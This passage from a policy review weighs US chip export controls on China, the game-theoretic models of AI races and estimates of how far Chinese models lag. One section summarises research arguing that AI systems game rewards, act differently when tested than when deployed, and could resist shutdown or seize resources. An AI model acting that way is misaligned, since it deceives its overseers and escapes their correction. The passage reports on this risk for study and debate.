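In their review of academic and policy writing about an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report similar criticisms, including that the idea exaggerates China's abilities and encourages a self-reinforcing military build-up.

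In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, challenges the idea that a lead would be worth so much. Abiri writes that race rhetoric in both countries serves as an argument against regulation, yet the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country gains less from racing alone than believers in dominance think. But human researchers did most of the work during those months. A lead might last longer if AI took over the research, the case that most worries those believers.

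### What the controls might provoke

Paul Triolo, who works for a consultancy that advises companies on China, applies this reasoning to chip controls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He argues that American officials and researchers started with a reasonable worry about anyone misusing advanced AI, then directed nearly all of it at China. He puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't show how he reached that figure. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need. Triolo also argues that no worldwide system of AI safety rules can work without China.

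He most fears a crisis in which one side seems close to AGI. Nobody would know exactly how close it was, and the other side might consider attacking its data centers. American developers depend on chips from Taiwan's TSMC, so the crisis might also prompt Beijing to move against Taiwan. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The controls may also add to the danger because Beijing has less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if Chinese companies can't buy their best chips.

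These are predictions, and Beijing claimed Taiwan long before Taiwan made AI chips. Triolo is less convincing when he writes that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection to its military. This may be true, but it doesn't prevent the military from using their models.

Triolo wants Washington and Beijing to begin talks on AGI, and suggests building confidence by loosening controls on chips used to run trained models. This resembles Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. This approach would work better for talks and inspections than for chips, because Washington can't take chips back if Beijing cheats.

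### The Chinese government's account

Beijing describes the controls as containment and says that China has a right to develop. When Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, he listed "China's development right" among four red lines for the United States, alongside Taiwan, democracy and human rights, and China's political system (Xinhua, *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines*, 2024). He called containing China "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail" (The Washington Times, 2024). He also criticized "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies (American Presidency Project).

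China's government made the same case after the November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

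Two days later Xi was conciliatory. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries had established "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and they agreed to draw up an action plan for it (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

A government that felt threatened would probably talk this way, but so would one that wanted the chips for its army. The official position also leaves the question of military use largely unanswered. On November 12, 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research for China's military, had obtained H200s despite the controls. Spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not aware of the situation and that China opposed "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese institutions (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretning national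 security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)).

Some Chinese commentators are as sure of their country's innocence as Acheson was of America's. In the Global Times opinion column *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), a senior editor at the People's Daily writes that China is "clearly a defensive power" and that American talk of AI in warfare reveals America's own aggressive intentions. The column makes the mistake Jervis described, because it treats China's good intentions as obvious and America's fear as evidence of American hostility.

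### Whether the controls came first

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already pursuing advanced chips and military technology before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published *Made in China 2025*, a plan for ten advanced industries, in 2015. Military-civil fusion and the national AI plan also came before the 2022 controls, so the controls can't have caused any of these policies.

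Those who blame rivalry answer that American restrictions began even earlier. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited technology sales to Communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which the Global Times column treats as the forerunner of today's controls. In 2015, Washington blocked sales of Intel chips for several Chinese supercomputers. In 2018, it temporarily cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts after ZTE broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.

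They also argue that China sped up after 2022. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The chip fund's size gives a rough indication of Beijing's effort:

| Round of the fund | Size (billion yuan) | Increase on the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

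The bigger increase came after the 2022 controls, as this argument predicts. But the fund was already growing and chip factories were becoming more expensive everywhere, and three figures aren't enough to separate these causes from the effect of American pressure. The 2019 round also followed the actions against ZTE and Huawei, so it doesn't show what China would have spent without that pressure.

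The order of events shows that the 2022 controls didn't start China's drive for self-reliance, but it can't show whether they strengthened it. Each side can also choose a starting date that makes the other look responsible. Americans can start with China's 2017 plan, and Chinese officials can start with CoCom.

*Made in China 2025* also covered electric cars and farm machinery, which American export controls hardly touched. China still invested heavily in electric cars, which suggests that Beijing doesn't need American restrictions to want an industry of its own. But it might have moved more slowly on chips if it had trusted American companies to keep supplying them.

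If Washington loosened the controls and kept them loose, whether Beijing became more cooperative would be a better test of its aims than its spending on chips. Washington has not tried this for long. It opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026 but restricted chip rentals that November, which gave Beijing little reason to believe the looser policy would last.

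## The view that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it

Most of the fears described so far would ease if Beijing's aims became friendlier and Washington believed it, but people who mainly fear an accident would feel little relief. They think the worst outcome of advanced AI is a system its own developers can't control, which could happen in California as easily as in Hangzhou. To them, a rival's intentions matter less than how carefully both countries build AI and how much time they have to do it.

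### Losing control without an enemy

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written for scholars of international relations, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it. Developers can't specify everything they want, they write, so they train AI by rewarding measurable results that only approximate it. Capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody intended, and some break explicit rules to do so. The rewards also shape what a system does without revealing why it does it, so a system could behave well in training and differently in use. Tests may miss this, because leading models can often detect when they are being tested.

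The next step in the argument is that more resources would help a system reach almost any goal, and so would preventing people from switching it off. A system far more capable than people, with goals that differed from theirs, might therefore take resources people need without being hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone running a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

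Nobody has built such a system, and how likely one is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems came up earlier, has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. The paper answers that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine and were dangerous anyway. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the risk, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is.

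Intent still matters if the developers keep control, because someone then decides what the system is for. Let *s* be the chance that the winner of a race keeps control of its AI, and *h* the chance that it then badly abuses its power. If both disasters are equally bad, the chance of one or the other is:

danger = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *h*

The table uses the same invented values of *h* as the discussion of Amodei's ranking, 0.1 for the United States and 0.4 for China.

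| Chance that the winner keeps control | Danger if the United States wins | Danger if China wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Someone who is confident that the winner would keep control of its AI should care a great deal about who wins. If the chance of keeping control is 50 percent, replacing a Chinese winner with an American one lowers the danger by 0.15, while raising an American winner's chance to 70 percent lowers it by 0.18. Much of the disagreement between this view and Amodei's is about the value of that chance, *s*, and whether trying to win would reduce it.

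### Why racing might make an accident more likely

The three risks in the paper's title are that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The authors are moderately worried about war, partly because competition could push governments to automate nuclear decisions, which has a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. They doubt that either country would attack the other's data centers soon, because officials tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. The same complacency could lead officials to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

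A race adds to that risk because building advanced AI carefully takes longer than building it without much regard for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that much safety research consists of studying existing systems, and that racing gives researchers less time with each generation before the next one arrives. Racing also moves people and computing power from safety to improving capabilities and fending off rivals.

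A race among several developers also creates the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Suppose five developers independently judge whether an unsafe system is safe to build, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent, even if none of them is malicious.

### Limits on both countries

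Someone who holds this view can support restricting chips, but has no reason to restrict only China's. On this view, a large American training run is also dangerous, and an unlimited supply of chips to American companies is part of the problem.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. It argues that self-improving AI would need huge additions of computing capacity, so even a crude cap would delay it significantly. A second proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. As Hatz describes it, participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together withhold chips and other essentials from countries that stayed out. China could presumably join, whereas Chinese companies have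 no such option under the current headquarters test.

Rules that apply to both countries can still favor one of them. If each could add the same amount of computing capacity, the United States would keep its lead. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American nuclear dominance. China could raise the same objection to a cap on new data centers.

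Rendall and colleagues point out two other difficulties. Governments would have to accept enough monitoring to verify any limit, and better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. They have more hope for joint safety research, which might succeed even if other agreements fail. A country could also share its safety methods without an agreement, since it gains nothing if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

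### A race model with capability and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this kind of race mathematically. Its variables include capability and "enmity", which measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory. Enmity is similar to intent but not identical. A government might dread a rival's victory because it wants to dominate or because it fears domination.

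In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Luck gives each a capability *c* between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s*. The payoffs are:

| Result | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It builds a safe AI | 1 |
| A rival builds a safe AI | 1 − *e* |
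| The winner causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to taking risks. When μ is large, cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival that has taken the same precautions. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

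(ε/μ) × *s* × *e* = ε/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity, *e*, to 0.5 raises each team's safety level to 1.

Now suppose that every team's capability is public. What matters then is Δ, the gap between the best team and the next best. The second team can overtake a leader whose safety is *s* by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It will do this if it prefers a risky victory of its own to a safer one by the leader, which means that *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*). The most safety the leader can afford is therefore:

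*s* = Δ/*e*

Again, the maximum is 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, the leader has a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise that chance to 60 percent.

The enmity in this last calculation is the second team's, so the more Beijing dreads an American victory, the less safety American developers can maintain. Suppose a chip rule widened the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised China's enmity from 0.6 to 0.9. The leader's safety would fall from 50 to 44 percent.

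The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually increases it, although there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. The paper's most surprising result is that the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. Making capabilities public can still be safer than letting each team know only its own, as in the second row.

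Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. Their model also gives some support to restricting China's access to chips, if that would remove China as a competitor or leave it far behind without making it much more hostile.

### What the model leaves out

Each team chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and respond. Capability is a matter of luck, so nobody can invest in it or take it away from a rival. Once one team wins, the others stop. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster hurts every team equally, but a government that expected a rival's accident to stay within the rival's borders would worry about it less.

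*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes the choice to one that governments might face. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses", which removes that risk but slows the state down. A state that pauses can still win. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

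The authors let a catastrophe cost more than a safe victory is worth. If *C* is that cost and *W* is the winner's advantage over a safe loser, Armstrong and colleagues' scale can express the same preferences:

*e* = *W*/(1 + *C*)

With *W* at 1, raising *C* from 0 to 3 lowers enmity from 1 to 0.25. In these models, a government that becomes more afraid of losing control behaves just like one that has become less hostile to its rival. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore make a race safer even if the two governments didn't trust each other any more.

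The next table shows how large *C* must be for pausing to be the better choice. It uses the formulas from Roussel and colleagues and assumes that the winner takes everything and that both states have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence requires.

| State | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always better to pause | 1.4 |
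| The state behind that leader | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing. If both states put *C* at 2, the leader pauses and its rival races to catch up, whereas two evenly matched states could both pause if they trusted each other. If both put *C* at 5, the lead helps, because the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival then prefers to pause too.

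Other models revise the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low enough, while self-interest alone can keep them at a safe pace if it is high enough, and either can happen at levels in between.

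In their model, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that delays in seeing what a rival has done can keep a race going, and that doubts about whether the rival is rational do more damage. These results are consistent with the earlier one, which found that knowing a rival is close is dangerous when two teams will race whatever happens. Two governments trying to keep a bargain are in a different position, because each needs to know whether the other is keeping it.

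### Amodei's two-year lead

The formula *s* = Δ/*e* also gives a reason for chip controls, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Amodei made the same point in practical terms in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. He said that if the United States and China were level, both would rationally keep pushing ahead, but if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front.

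He thought the United States could gain such a lead either by moving faster, which would leave it less time to be careful, or by holding China back. He preferred export controls because they widen the gap without requiring American developers to hurry, though he said the plan might not work. His company benefits from the controls, but that doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

The first difficulty is that the US does not have a two-year lead. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. A country that is six months ahead loses its lead if it spends six months on safety. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, doubts that secrecy would preserve a larger lead. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Ord expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate, leaving little time for safety work at the end. He therefore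 opposes putting that work off until powerful AI is close.

Trying to build a lead might also make China hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would not attack first, and that Washington could then make Beijing accept its safety rules without too much harm. Amodei's version of the strategy avoids some of this problem because withholding chips doesn't directly speed up American work, but it gives China's government a reason to spend more on catching up.

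The research is mixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that a player's position in the race affected how safely it developed the technology, but describes that result as exploratory and the race as highly simplified. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is well behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided it isn't very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. Chip controls could have that effect if they left China far enough behind.

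### Whether the leader would spend the time

In 2026, American AI companies became much more willing to talk about slowing down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, writing that investing in safety was no longer enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

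There is less evidence of companies giving up time. Anthropic did delay sales for safety when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which gave software makers a chance to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research, since the company can keep using the model internally, including to help build the next one. The six months in Amodei's argument would have to come out of development time.

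The government might not want to spend the time either. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. A larger lead wouldn't change that, and could even make officials more relaxed about the risk.

### Rivals at home

Even a company that wanted to use the American lead for safety could fall behind another American company. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In his model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning the market, but all three share the added risk of catastrophe.

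The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| What the companies do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows sharply and the others respond | Varies by company | 57% |
| All follow a rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
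| All follow the rule that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows down, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would if the same limit applied to all three.

The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also runs the model at 25 percent. The model also assumes that extra months of safety research greatly reduce the danger. If they don't, slowing down achieves much less. China is left out of the model. The best rule for the three companies takes 51 months longer than racing, so a two-year lead would run out well before they finished if China kept to the racing pace. The rule that adds 12 months would fit within such a lead but still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

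Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that a single law could address the problem of American rivals by binding them all. No law yet limits how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and, as Gan points out, has no provision on the speed of development. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

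A law of that kind could bind American companies without China's agreement and would let them use whatever lead they had, but it wouldn't stop Chinese developers from taking the same risks. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several leading laboratories in more than one country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Those would have to include Chinese laboratories if they were near the frontier, which the chip controls are meant to prevent.

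## The case for selling chips, and what restricting them has achieved

Supporters of chip sales generally accept that the United States is competing with China over AI, but they think the United States will do better if Chinese developers keep using American hardware than if they learn to manage without it. The best known supporter is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang (2026) argued that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

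That second principle, like Jake Sullivan's 2022 standard, concerns relative capability, and it allows some restrictions. Sullivan and Huang differ over how large the lead needs to be. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has roughly followed Huang's version, letting Nvidia apply to sell China the H200 while holding back its newer Blackwell chips. Sullivan called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

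### How sales might keep China dependent

The argument for selling chips begins with software. Programmers usually rely on a layer of software to translate their code into instructions for an AI chip, and Nvidia's version, CUDA, is built for Nvidia's own chips. A Chinese company that can buy those chips has little reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's. If it can't buy them, it has to make Huawei's work, and each fault its engineers report makes Huawei's chips easier for later customers to use. It also pays Huawei money that can go toward developing a better chip. In time, Huawei might sell its chips and software abroad, with Chinese models already adapted to run on them.

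Officials made this case when they allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said Washington shouldn't hand Huawei the entire Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for it with a weaker chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack."

This works only if Beijing tolerates a dependence that American officials openly describe as useful to them. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had offended senior Chinese officials, who then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Washington had also shown the risk of dependence that April, when it suddenly blocked sales of the same chip. By December, Sacks himself was saying that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted its own semiconductors.

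Chinese companies may not want what their government wants. Many have gone to great trouble to rent or smuggle Nvidia chips, so the demand that Huang describes is real, but Beijing can overrule the companies.

A second difficulty is that sales add to China's capability immediately, while any damage to Huawei comes later. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that H200 exports would increase China's supply of advanced computing power and do little to slow the country's own chip program. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with its flagship about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. That output would be equivalent to roughly 750,000 H100s. The H200 matches the H100's computing speed and has more memory.

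If China imported 500,000 H200s a year, and the lost business cut Huawei's output by a fifth, the result would be:

500,000 − (0.2 × 750,000) = 350,000

China would gain the equivalent of 350,000 H100s a year. Huawei's output would have to fall by two-thirds before the sales left China with less computing power. The import figure and the one-fifth drop in Huawei's output are invented, but they show that the dependence argument has to rest on later years, when Huawei might have grown more slowly because it had fewer customers.

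It is doubtful that Nvidia's sales in China would hurt Huawei much while Huawei's main limit is production. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it would lose few sales to Nvidia. Its engineers might still lose some of the feedback that helps them improve their software, which is perhaps the strongest remaining argument for selling chips to China.

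The H200 also performs better than its age suggests. IFP estimated that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to build a training cluster as capable as an American Blackwell cluster by spending about 50 percent more. The two chips were close to equal for much of the work of running trained models.

### What Nvidia and the government earn

Nvidia makes money from every chip it sells to China, and it has pushed hard to be allowed to sell them. City Journal reports that the administration reversed its H20 ban after Huang lobbied Trump and the White House directly. The government also gained a financial interest in the sales when it arranged to take 15 percent of H20 revenue, and later 25 percent of the price of H200s.

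Supporters also say that Chinese sales pay for American research. Nvidia's accounts only modestly support this. China, including Hong Kong, provided about 13 percent of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Over the next year the company lost most of its H20 sales, but its total revenue still grew by more than 60 percent. Buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. If that demand fell, Chinese customers would matter more to its research budget.

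While chips are scarce, a chip sold to China may be one that an American company doesn't get. Senator Jim Banks proposed giving American buyers the right of first refusal, which would mean that Nvidia sold China only the chips American companies didn't want. The proposal is consistent with Huang's own principle that America should come first.

Some people who don't sell chips also criticize the controls, but more modestly. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written when Washington blocked the H20, accepts that such steps might give the United States more time, but argues that the country would gain more from keeping foreign talent, improving education and building research infrastructure. None of that requires selling chips to China, so a government could accept the criticism and keep the controls.

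### If superintelligence is not near

The February 2026 Brookings commentary defends sales on different grounds. It says strict controls would make sense if superintelligence were a few years away and only the best American chips could produce it. If no such breakthrough is coming, it says, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

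Brookings thought the second possibility was more likely because scaling AI models with more data and computing power seemed to have "hit a wall." It expected further progress to come from useful applications. Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman had also said that the right policy depends on whether AI speeds up toward superintelligence or levels off, so the two sides largely agree on what should determine the policy.

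AI capabilities did not plateau. Epoch combines many tests into one score of general ability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that scores have risen faster since developers added reasoning to their models in late 2024, and that the new model beat that faster trend. In early December, the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI.

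Brookings based its case for selling chips on slow AI progress, so by its own reasoning that case is weaker now that progress is fast. Fast progress doesn't prove that a decisive breakthrough is close, though, so the case for the strictest controls is still open to doubt. The debate over controls has also shifted toward the prospect of fast progress. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, at the center of that debate. Rhodium expects Washington to settle on a policy between trading chips for Chinese concessions and enforcing the rules strictly.

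Brookings also argued that the controls weren't very effective, since Chinese companies had built highly capable models despite them. This argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

### China's shortage of computing power

The economic historian Chris Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging the controls' success by how well China makes chips, how sophisticated its models are, and how much of the AI infrastructure market it supplies.

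China is furthest behind in making chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its flagship has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300:

1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28, or about 4 percent

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches the same 4 percent share, although it assumes Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026. It projects that the share will fall to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubles its output, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Somala and Bye think Huawei will remain about four years behind until at least 2030.

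To get around its manufacturing problem, Huawei plans to make larger chips, design them to favor the lower-precision numbers that AI increasingly uses, and connect 8,192 of them in a single system, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. But connecting so many chips slows communication between the more distant ones. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030. Nvidia is expected to use it in 2028, with better layers.

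Satellite images give a partial check on these estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia by counting the cooling units on its roofs. It uses the heat those units can remove to estimate how much electricity the computers use, and then how many chips that would run. The result is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably among the largest in China. Colossus 2, the world's leading data center, is in the United States and has about 14 times as much computing power.

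| Comparison | China's figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production and Nvidia's, 2026 | 4% |
| The Horinger site and Colossus 2 | 7% |
| Computing power delivered to each country since 2022 | 14% |

The last row comes from the Epoch Brief, which reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China does better on this measure partly because it could legally buy Nvidia's A800s and H20s for much of the period. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count toward other countries' shares, so even the 14 percent understates how much computing power those companies can use.

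It is harder to say how much of this shortage comes from the controls. The limits on chipmaking machines clearly hold Huawei back, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Without the controls, Alibaba would probably still have bought far fewer chips than Microsoft. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

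### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model, American or other, first matched an open-weight model's score on a broad set of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best model by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

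Other measures give a longer lag. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was China's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the closed models when Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared them for Epoch in October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months on Epoch's general index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long, and their limit was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was:

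log₂(1.74) × 5.5 = 0.80 × 5.5 = 4.4 months

The writer Dan Wang gives the highest estimate of the American lead, six to nine months, in *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

| What is compared | Date | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Broad tests, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index, average gap | September 2026 | 4 months |
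| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Overall judgment of leading laboratories | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different skills. A developer can be nearly level at everyday programming but well behind at finding software flaws. The estimates also cover different models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, after the cybersecurity comparison.

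The measured gap is also smaller just after a Chinese release than just before one. Raschka's lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed without a better open-weight model. The lag at release had been 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for the earlier Kimi K3, which suggests that China is catching up, though that is based on only three models.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to follow the gap over several years, because each suits a particular era of AI. Once the leading models get nearly every question right, weaker models can catch up on the test while falling further behind at harder work. All of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached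 these scores earlier in private.

A model that is a few months behind can still be capable of serious harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have had more computing power than the export rules seem to allow, partly through smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. The department made the announcement on the same day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

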